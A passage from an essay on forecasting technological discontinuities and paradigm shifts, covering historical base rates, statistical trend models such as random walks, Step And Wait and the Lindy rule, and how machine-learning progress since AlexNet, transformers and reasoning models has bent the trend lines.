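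Sempere and AI Impacts had both examined eight of the same technologies, so the guess could be checked against those. AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of the eight. Sempere thought this suggested that a third was about right, though he noted that eight cases are weak evidence. If the true share is 32%, finding two discontinuities in eight technologies is about as likely as finding three.

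He also estimated the yearly chance of a big discontinuity. Excluding printing, the first one came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump. For a technology chosen at random, it suggests about 0.1% a year, because only about a tenth of technologies have a large, robust discontinuity. The 0.1% rate matches AI Impacts' figure of 0.001. But the waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single case.

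Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology has a big discontinuity at some point in its history. But he was replying in a debate about whether AI would jump around the time it first reached roughly human-level intelligence, and a jump at one particular time is much less likely than a jump at some point in the technology's history. If the 24% were spread evenly over a century, for example, each decade would have a 2.4% chance.

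Shah had other reasons for a lower estimate for AI. Many people had worked on it for sixty years, so they had probably already found most of the easy large gains. Nobody could point to a likely cause of a jump. He thought physics had made nuclear weapons and spaceflight predictable, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The jump under discussion was also far bigger than most of Sempere's. For these reasons, he put the probability well below 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole argument was wrong.

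Shah also questioned some of the cases. Sempere had counted petroleum because its use grew rapidly after about 1850, but the use of any product grows rapidly when it replaces a worse one. Shah thought the relevant metric was something like people's ability to heat their homes, which may have improved gradually.

I spread the chance of a jump evenly over a century, but jumps don't fall at random dates. Airplanes jumped ahead of ships exactly when they could first cross the ocean. If human-level AI depends on such a threshold, a jump there is more likely than an even spread implies. Shah's reply is therefore stronger against someone who applies the 24% directly than against someone who has a specific reason to expect a threshold.

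Another reader of the survey thought the distinction almost useless, because a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can make nearly anything look continuous. The reader suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, such as the Aztecs when they encountered large ships. This is a fair criticism of how useful the counts are to a government, but it matters less to a forecaster who wants to know whether a particular trend will continue.

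### What happens around a major advance

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns that Korzekwa noticed while working on the AI Impacts cases. He had not tested them rigorously, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

Early versions of a technology are nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa argues that this is because inventors racing to a milestone give up everything else to reach it. Alcock and Brown's bomber had the range to cross the Atlantic, but it carried no bombs and crash-landed in Ireland.

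A technology that works badly can be far ahead of its trend on one metric. The 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace estimates that a ship would have been quicker for messages over about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks. A forecaster who judged the technology by that cable's usefulness would have badly underrated it, because the cable of 1866 lasted.

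Korzekwa's second pattern is rapid improvement after the first version. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Early versions leave many easy improvements, and engineers learn faster once they have a working example. But progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology.

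Korzekwa also found that progress had often sped up before the famous advance. Argon flashes and electrical discharge lamps had already overtaken older lights before the laser, and an earlier drug known as the "magic bullet" had transformed the treatment of syphilis before penicillin. These forerunners often shrank or removed the discontinuity he had expected. The pattern may be trivial, because technology as a whole was accelerating for most of the period, and when progress is accelerating, any advance follows unusually fast progress.

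Experts also tend to disagree until the last moment about what will work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to fail entirely, though they mostly agreed on what the problem was. Forecasters can learn only so much from a lack of expert consensus, because experts also disagree about many things that never work.

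Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the first pattern. The United States needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little fissile material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa thinks that without those pressures, they would probably have built a useless test device first. Such a device could have been powerful but too large or fragile to use in war. A weak device would be hard to reconcile with the chain reaction's threshold.

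### How accurate past forecasts were

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded old forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The forecasts were as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

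*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39% succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gives them wider windows, such as 18 years for a forecast made thirty years ahead.

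Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, then examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including ones about population, energy and the economy. Her team extracted 769 from 16 documents, verified 435 and analysed 423. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion. Beyond ten years, though, accuracy did not vary with the time horizon. Over 40% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess could not be verified, and these may have differed from the rest.

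Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s publications, including one novel, and had ten senior Army scientists grade their accuracy from 0 to 1. The 637 assessments averaged 0.76.

This is compatible with the 14%, because the two studies scored forecasts very differently. Kott and Perconti's graders asked whether a technology would exist by 2020 in any developed country, even if only in experimental use. A forecast still counted as correct if the technology had arrived fifteen years early, whereas Fye and colleagues' rule could have marked it wrong. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit. Their result is better evidence that experts can predict which technologies will arrive than that they can predict when.

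Forecasts about information technology scored 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. An earlier review by Albright of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than half correct in other fields. Albright suggested that computing already had sustained trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend.

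Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation that is common in such studies. They graded only the forecasts people had made and did not count new technologies that nobody had predicted. On such a test, a forecaster in 1900 who predicted faster liners, faster trains and higher balloons could have scored close to 100% without mentioning the airplane.

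## Building paradigm shifts into a trend model

A forecaster in 1900 could not have worked out how fast an airplane would cross the Atlantic in 1919, but could have allowed for the chance that something would cross faster than ships. Forecasters have four main ways to do this. They can widen the error bars around a trend, treat progress as a series of steps, add a yearly chance that the trend will change, or judge how long a situation will last from how long it has lasted.

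### Wider error bars

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model gives a formula for the error bars. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to the logarithm of the cost, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from τ future shocks, each with variance K², because the variances of independent shocks add up. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and since the same error repeats every year, its variance after τ years is τ² times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In a twenty-year forecast from ten years of data, misjudging the drift contributes twice as much variance as future shocks.

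In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 2 for five changes but only 1.07 for 33.

The method needs only a series of past costs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Using five yearly changes at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as it predicts. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks are not independent. They therefore added a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well.

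Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, but estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for other faults in the model, possibly including changes of slope that it doesn't capture. The sample is also easier to forecast than technologies are in practice. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done, and one of the 13 series they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. About three-quarters of the remaining series are for chemicals.

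Their forecast for solar modules has wide error bars. With 33 yearly price changes, a drift of −0.10 and K of 0.15, the median price in 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, down from 82 cents in 2013. The 95% range runs from 2 cents to a little over a dollar, and there is a 5% chance that the price will be higher than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, that chance would be about 1%.

Forecasts of how widely people will use a technology can be just as uncertain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a median forecast of about 85 petawatt-hours of solar power a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, even though solar technology is already in mass production.

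If the data used to fit the model include a past paradigm shift, the model estimates larger shocks and its forecasts have wider error bars. For example, laboratories switched to a new generation of DNA sequencing machines around 2008. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing has a K of 0.83, the largest in the sample, so a typical shock more than doubles the cost or cuts it by more than half.

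The data from before the first shift contain no such warning. The record speed of Atlantic liners rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 1.3% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If the same relation holds for ships, K is about 0.03, and the 95% range for 1919 ends at about 40 knots even with correlated shocks. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic that year at 106 knots, about eight standard deviations above the forecast, a result that has almost no probability under the model.

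Refitting the model in 1919 would have raised K to about 0.24 because of the single jump, and the 95% range for 1929 would have run from about 19 to 1,600 knots. The error bars were therefore much too narrow before the shift and too wide to be very useful just after it. This is partly because the model assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, which fits one enormous jump among dozens of small changes badly. When Farmer and Lafond simulated more extreme shocks, these mostly increased the errors of short forecasts. They found little reason in their cost data to include such shocks, but those data covered only technologies that already existed.

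Choosing a different kind of trend does not help much either. Under Wright's law, cost falls with the total number of units produced instead of with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

### Steps and waits

Under the random walk, a technology makes some progress in a typical year. Sood and Tellis, two marketing researchers, instead describe many periods of no improvement and then spurts of large improvements. Gas-discharge lighting, for instance, stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A forecaster who extended either lamp's recent trend could have been wrong both times about which would lead.

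Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They counted any improvement in the best product on sale as a step, however small, and modelled the size of each step separately from the wait before it. In simplified notation:

expected step = M × a × e^(effect of known conditions)

expected wait = W × b × e^(effect of known conditions)

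M and W are the same for all technologies, while a and b describe how large a particular technology's steps are and how long its waits usually are. The conditions include the year the technology was introduced and how many rivals it has. Actual steps and waits vary around these averages according to gamma distributions, a flexible family for positive quantities.

A new technology has too short a history to fix a and b, so the model borrows from the others. If the known conditions have no effect, the forecast of the next wait works out as a weighted average:

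next wait = w × own average wait + (1 − w) × typical wait of other technologies

The weight w is zero for a technology that has not yet taken a step and approaches one as steps accumulate. This lets a forecaster make a prediction for a product that has just gone on sale.

To fit the model, Sood and colleagues collected the dates and sizes of past steps from technical journals, company histories and museum records. The sample covered 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries, with 804 years of data in total. Steps varied widely in size and frequency. Incandescent bulbs took a step of about 12% every 20 years, while optical fibre became about nine times as fast every two years.

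Sood and colleagues then held back the five most recent years of data and tried to predict them. The table gives the median error in the logarithm of performance for their model and some other models, with and without the information about known conditions. The Bass and Gompertz models are S-curves with different shapes from the logistic.

| Model | Error without conditions | Error with conditions |
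|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An error of 0.13 means the forecast was off by about 14%, while 0.45 means about 57%. Step And Wait was the most accurate model, but without the extra information it only narrowly beat a forecast that nothing would change for five years. With that information, it tied with three of the smooth curves on a second measure, percentage error.

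The medians also hide the cases that matter most here. Step And Wait seems better at recognising a technology that is standing still than at predicting a leap. Its error rounds to zero on five technologies, presumably because it predicted no step and none came. But on LED lighting, every model in the comparison was wrong by a factor of at least three, and they must have missed a large improvement, since the best LED on sale could hardly get worse. Step And Wait was also wrong by a factor of four on laser printers and five on magneto-optical storage.

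The model also treats each paradigm as a separate series with a known starting date. A forecaster in 1903 could have used it to estimate roughly how airplanes would improve, based on how other machines had improved, but a forecaster in 1900 would have had to supply the date of the first airplane. Forecasters could avoid this by fitting the steps to an envelope curve, such as the record for crossing the Atlantic by any means. But sail and steam alone give very few steps of that size to learn from, and Sood and colleagues tested the model only on individual technologies.

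### A yearly chance of a shift

With so few past shifts to fit, a forecaster can assume a hazard rate, the probability per year that a shift occurs if it has not occurred yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the time already waited does not affect how likely the next step is. This is a special case of the gamma distribution that Sood and colleagues use for waits.

Suppose a metric grows by 0.05 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 5%. Each year there is a 5% chance of a paradigm shift that triples this rate to 0.15, and the faster growth then lasts. Without a shift, the metric reaches e^(0.05 × 20) ≈ 2.7 times its starting level after 20 years. If the shift comes after s years, it reaches:

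level after 20 years = e^(0.05 × s + 0.15 × (20 − s)) = e^(3 − 0.1 × s)

The chance that no shift has happened within s years is 0.95^s. This falls to one half after 13.5 years, so the median outcome is e^(3 − 1.35) ≈ 5.2 times the starting level. There is a 10% chance of a shift within the first 2.05 years, so the 90th percentile is e^(3 − 0.205) ≈ 16 times the starting level. In 36% of cases no shift happens, and the final level is 2.7 times the starting level.

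The forecast needs only two inputs beyond the old trend, but both are guesses, so the next table shows results for different values of each. Each cell gives the median and then the 90th percentile, as multiples of the starting level.

| Yearly chance of a shift | Growth doubles | Growth triples | Growth rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 and 4.4 | 2.7 and 7.0 | 2.7 and 18 |
| 5% | 3.8 and 6.7 | 5.2 and 16 | 9.9 and 98 |
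| 10% | 5.3 and 7.0 | 10 and 18 | 40 and 121 |

The median does not change until the chance of a shift within 20 years exceeds 50%, which requires a hazard rate of about 3.4% a year. At a hazard rate of 3%, the chance of a shift is 46%, but a forecaster who published only the median would give the same number as one who ignored paradigm shifts.

Historical base rates still leave a wide range of guesses. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities at a rate of 0.1% per year or 1.4% per data point. If the metric has one data point a year and growth triples after a shift, the first rate leaves even the 90th percentile at 2.7, while the second raises it to 9.5. Those rates are also for sudden jumps, not changes of slope. The size of the change varies too. Book production grew about 2.4 times as fast after the printing press, while the superconducting temperature rose about 14 times as fast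 after 1987.

The form of the shift also matters. If the shift triples the level once instead of tripling the growth rate, and only one shift is possible, the median and the 90th percentile are both about 8.2. The median is higher than in the original example, but the 90th percentile is much lower. A careful forecaster would try several forms and add the ordinary random-walk errors to each.

A constant hazard rate is also hard to reconcile with the threshold effects behind several of the jumps described earlier. In 1905, an airplane had essentially no chance of crossing the Atlantic, because none had the range. By 1919, several crews were competing to do it. An average rate over the whole period would have been too high at the start and too low at the end.

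### The Lindy rule

If a forecaster knows nothing about what causes a shift, even the hazard rate has no obvious value. The Lindy rule derives one from the time that has already passed. If a situation has lasted a years, then:

P(change within t years) = t / (t + a)

The median remaining time equals a, the time elapsed so far. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the formula gives about a one in 900 million chance of an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance is 60/70, or 86%.

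The formula assumes only that the forecaster arrives at a random moment in the situation's lifetime, so the share of that lifetime already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The situation will end within t years if that share is at least a / (t + a), which has a probability of t / (t + a). To apply the formula, the forecaster only needs to know when the situation began.

For crewed, powered flight in 1900, the forecast depends almost entirely on which event starts the clock:

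| Starting event | Years elapsed by 1900 | Chance within four years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's design, 1799 | 101 | 4% | 2001 |
| Chanute's survey, 1894 | 6 | 40% | 1906 |
| Langley's powered models, 1896 | 4 | 50% | 1904 |
| Wilbur Wright's kite, 1899 | 1 | 80% | 1901 |

The wait for a geyser's next eruption can be measured from its last one, but the airplane had never been invented before, so a forecaster had to decide when the wait began. Cayley's design is a good starting point because it set out the kind of machine that eventually flew. Langley's uncrewed flights are a better starting point if the forecaster is waiting for a crewed version of something that had already flown. The kite is a good choice only in hindsight, since almost nobody outside the Wright family had a reason to notice it in 1900.

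The outcome is only weak evidence that Langley's flights were the right starting point, because it is a single success. The rule's record over time cannot show which starting point is right either. Suppose a forecaster had started the clock in 1799 and said every year that flight had an even chance of arriving within the time already elapsed. Flight arrived within that time only for forecasts made after about 1851. If the clock starts in 1896, the dividing line falls around 1900. Flight arrives in time for half of the forecasts whatever the starting date, because the dividing line is always the midpoint of the wait.

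The choice of 1900 also breaks the rule's only assumption, which is that the date falls at random within the wait for flight. The comparison uses 1900 because the Wrights flew soon afterwards. A forecaster in 1900 who used the Cayley clock to give flight a 4% chance within four years was applying the rule properly and was unlucky. The same clock implied only a one in three chance by 1950, the date by which H. G. Wells expected a successful airplane.

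The rule also implies that the change will come eventually, since t / (t + a) approaches 1 as t grows. It would therefore predict eventual success for perpetual motion machines, which inventors have been trying to build for centuries. A forecaster has to judge separately whether the change is possible. Physics rules out perpetual motion, for example, and birds and gliders suggested that flight was possible.

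Another weakness is that the implied hazard rate keeps falling. It equals one divided by the time elapsed, so on the Cayley clock it fell from about 10% a year in 1809 to 1% in 1900, even though engines and gliders were far better by then. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which applies the rule to AI, considers the opposite worry, that each new paradigm will be harder to find than the last. It argues that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant.

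A forecaster can allow for this by measuring the wait in effort instead of years:

P(change) = future effort / (future effort + past effort)

If effort has always grown at a steady exponential rate g, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−g × t), which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of g. The 5% in the earlier example would then correspond to a field whose effort grows by about 5% a year. This gives the 5% guess some basis. Measuring by effort also suits flight better than measuring by calendar time, since Chanute said that engineers had avoided the subject until recently. But nobody has a good measure of the effort spent on flying machines between 1799 and 1900, and not all effort is equally useful. Langley, for example, spent far more on his crewed machine than the Wrights did on theirs.

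Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only for cases of true ignorance and says that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. An engineer in 1900 who knew about Lilienthal's measurements and Langley's models was not truly ignorant. The rule is most useful as a starting point that forecasters can adjust using such knowledge.

### Updating the chance of a shift

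These models provide a spread of outcomes. A forecaster in 1900 could not have used any of them to predict that the next paradigm would be the airplane, or that it would arrive in 1903. The spread is still useful to someone planning a harbour or ordering a liner that should last thirty years, who may care more about a 10% chance of a much faster rival than about the median. But it will soon be out of date unless the forecaster keeps revising it.

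Evidence changes a probability through Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence is if the shift is near than if it is not. Under the Lindy rule, the odds of a change within t years are t to a, so on the Cayley clock the odds of flight within four years were 4 to 101 in 1900. If a forecaster thinks half-mile flights by powered models are ten times as likely if crewed flight is about to succeed, the odds become 40 to 101, or a 28% chance. With a ratio of three, the chance is 11%. The ratio is another guess, but stating it is better than restarting the clock at Langley, which raises the chance from 4% to 50% after a single event without requiring the forecaster to justify the increase.

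A forecaster should not raise the estimated chance of a breakthrough just because the number of rival technologies is growing. In the six markets that Sood and colleagues studied, improvements were smaller and came further apart when more technologies were competing. They suggest that the rivals were dividing a limited supply of money and researchers, though their study did not include research spending.

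The most informative indicators measure how far a technology is from a known threshold, such as the range needed to cross the Atlantic. At the end of 1913, extrapolating the exponential trend in distance records would have given mid-1916 as the date airplanes reached that range. Farmer and Lafond's formula can add error bars to this date if their relation between the rate of progress and the size of shocks, which they found for costs, also holds for distances. The relation gives a shock size, K, of about 0.3. The chance that airplanes have the necessary range is then about 5% by the end of 1914, 50% by mid-1916 and 85% by mid-1919, when Alcock and Brown made the crossing.

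This amounts to a hazard rate that starts near zero and rises as the distance record approaches the threshold. Each new record would have changed the forecast dates. The model still leaves out the war and whether anyone would try.

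## Machine learning since 2012: past changes of method and the trend lines

In machine learning, programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The field has changed its main methods several times since 2012. Researchers were measuring its progress during that time, so we can check how each change affected the trend lines. The best-known changes are AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. All three use neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so under a broader definition of "paradigm", the last two could count as improvements within a single paradigm.

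### AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. Most early entrants classified images using features that people had designed, such as particular patterns of edges. AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, instead passed each image through layers of small filters that it had learned from the training images.

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team again mislabelled at least 25%. Even so, AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether it measured the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

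That finding relies on only two years of earlier data, which is too little to show the normal rate of improvement. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. If the best program of 2011 had an error rate of about 25%, the rate had fallen by 3.2 points in a year. At that pace, AlexNet's further drop of 8.6 points would have taken 2.7 years. It took one, which makes the discontinuity less than two years. Had the earlier improvement been only 0.75 points, the same result would have counted as a discontinuity of more than ten years.

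AlexNet also made a new metric possible, the amount of calculation, or compute, needed to train a program to match its accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Hernandez and Brown which found that this amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. The series starts with AlexNet, just as the airspeed record starts with the airplane.

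### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and kept a compressed summary of what came before. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A transformer instead compares each word directly with other words in the passage. It can also process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

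Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute such improvements saved. They fitted an equation to 231 language models, relating each model's error to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% range roughly 5 to 14 months). When they treated transformers separately in the equation, transformers reduced the avoidable part of the error by 4.6%. An older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction (95% range 3.3 to 45.7).

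At the average rate of progress, a 7.2-fold saving is worth:

8 months × log(7.2) / log(2) ≈ 23 months

Even the top of the range, 45.7, equals less than four years of progress. To produce a ten-year discontinuity, a new method would have to cut the compute required by a factor of about 33,000 at once, which is more than the entire 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2014 to 2023. In a field that improves this quickly, a count of jumps measured in years of progress will miss almost every change of method.

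They also checked whether the rate of progress had changed. Progress seemed much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small when they split the data at other years. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to detect a modest one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different estimate by training their own LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM at the smallest scale, and 29 times less at a more demanding level of performance. Their fitted curves imply about a 77-fold saving at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, switching to an early transformer alone would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. By this estimate, the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency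 gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 20% in the earlier study.

Ho and colleagues could hardly have found such a pattern with their main equation, because it gives transformers nearly the same advantage at every scale. They also tried versions in which the effect of scale could vary, and these fitted almost as well, so the published results could not settle the question. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues test it directly, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They extrapolate far beyond that size to get their figure for 2023, and they concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

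### Why small tests can hide a large gain

For both designs, the avoidable error falls roughly as a power of compute:

avoidable error = constant × compute^(−exponent)

If the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with scale. Let C be the compute that the old method uses and C₀ the level at which the two methods are equally good. Then:

compute saving = (C / C₀)^(1 − old exponent / new exponent)

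Suppose the old exponent is three-quarters of the new one. In a test at 100 times C₀, the new method would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3, and in a project a million times larger than that test, by a factor of 100. If researchers test at a hundredth of C₀ instead, the new method needs about three times as much compute as the old one, and they would probably abandon it.

The transformer was already several times better in the smallest experiments, so its advantage was fairly easy to see. But when a change saves only a little compute at small scale, researchers can easily mistake it for an ordinary improvement, even if the saving grows with scale. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and nearly all of them saved about the same at every scale. Researchers have to repeat the test at several sizes to see whether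 a saving grows.

This also complicates the trend in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of similar transformers trained with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year, but compared with ordinary transformers it is always twice as efficient. A forecaster who extrapolates progress measured against LSTMs is therefore partly extrapolating the growth in training compute, which was about fourfold a year for notable models. If compute stopped growing, that part of the trend would stop too, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

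### Reasoning models and the change of slope

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through intermediate steps before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They use more compute for each answer than earlier models, and they generally do better on hard problems when they use more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. At the rate measured for earlier language models, that much progress would take a little over two years.

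This time the trend lines did become steeper. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, which is about 90% faster.

METR, a research non-profit, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measures the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported that this length doubled about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Lowering the end of the series by that much would lengthen the 89 days only to about 93, because the series contains about eight doublings. Epoch AI finds a smaller speed-up in METR's data, of 40% from October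 2024, presumably because it compares different periods.

The bend in the index came in April, five months before the release of reasoning models, which makes it harder to argue that they caused it. The table shows some of the models that set records on Epoch AI's index.

| Date | Model | Score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | no |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | no |
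| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | no |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | yes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | yes |

The record rose almost 6 points between February and May 2024 without any reasoning models. Some of that rise may be noise, because the uncertainty range for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 125 to 134.

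A bend in April could also be a statistical effect of something that happened in September. Suppose the score jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived and then rose by 15 points a year instead of 8. A fitted line that has to bend without a gap would bend before the jump, and the difference would be:

3 / (15 − 8) ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

So the timing fits either explanation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four metrics and checked how well they predicted later results. For the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests, the most accurate fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A later Epoch AI update put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models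 and 6 for the rest. These figures may change again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index.

Reasoning models are therefore the most likely cause of much of the change in slope, but the label covers several changes that happened within a few months. Developers also used more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so the future growth rate is uncertain.

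The speed-up may also be narrower than it appears in the overall index. The three metrics that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth metric, WeirdML, did not accelerate. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, which developers had not especially trained them to do. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change might not be visible in its data.

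METR's task lengths also track difficulty for AI unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot.

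GPT-4 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes in 2023, and METR's January table puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. The record crossed the easy stretch between those dates, just when progress seemed to speed up. But the easy stretch probably does not explain the change of slope, because when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's general ability instead of its task length, the rescaled points almost matched METR's original ones. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than those in the current set could include another unusually easy or hard stretch.

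### A forecast that progress would flatten

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data might already show the end of rapid growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to 15 record-setting models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve reached its midpoint, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025.

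The S-curve fitted past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising this same error, measured in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Squared errors in minutes also give almost all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on a task length of 150 minutes adds 225 to the total, while a tenfold error on a task length of 3 seconds adds less than 1. The S-curve's midpoint in June 2025 therefore depended mostly on a few models from the preceding year or so.

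Newer models soon passed the curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that on the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept up the exponential trend. Astral Codex Ten lists the preprint first among its examples of people who predicted too early that a trend would flatten.

The fitted curve had its midpoint in June 2025, which implied that task lengths would never exceed twice their level at that date. METR's January table lists 214 minutes for GPT-5, released two months later, and doubling that gives a rough and generous ceiling of about 7 hours. According to the educational organisation Globaia, the record had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

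The preprint also contains a more interesting model, which those releases did not refute. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

task length = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Both abilities follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They show mathematically that multiplying several S-curves, each starting later than the one before, can produce nearly exponential growth until the final one flattens. Progress continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time, as with an envelope curve.

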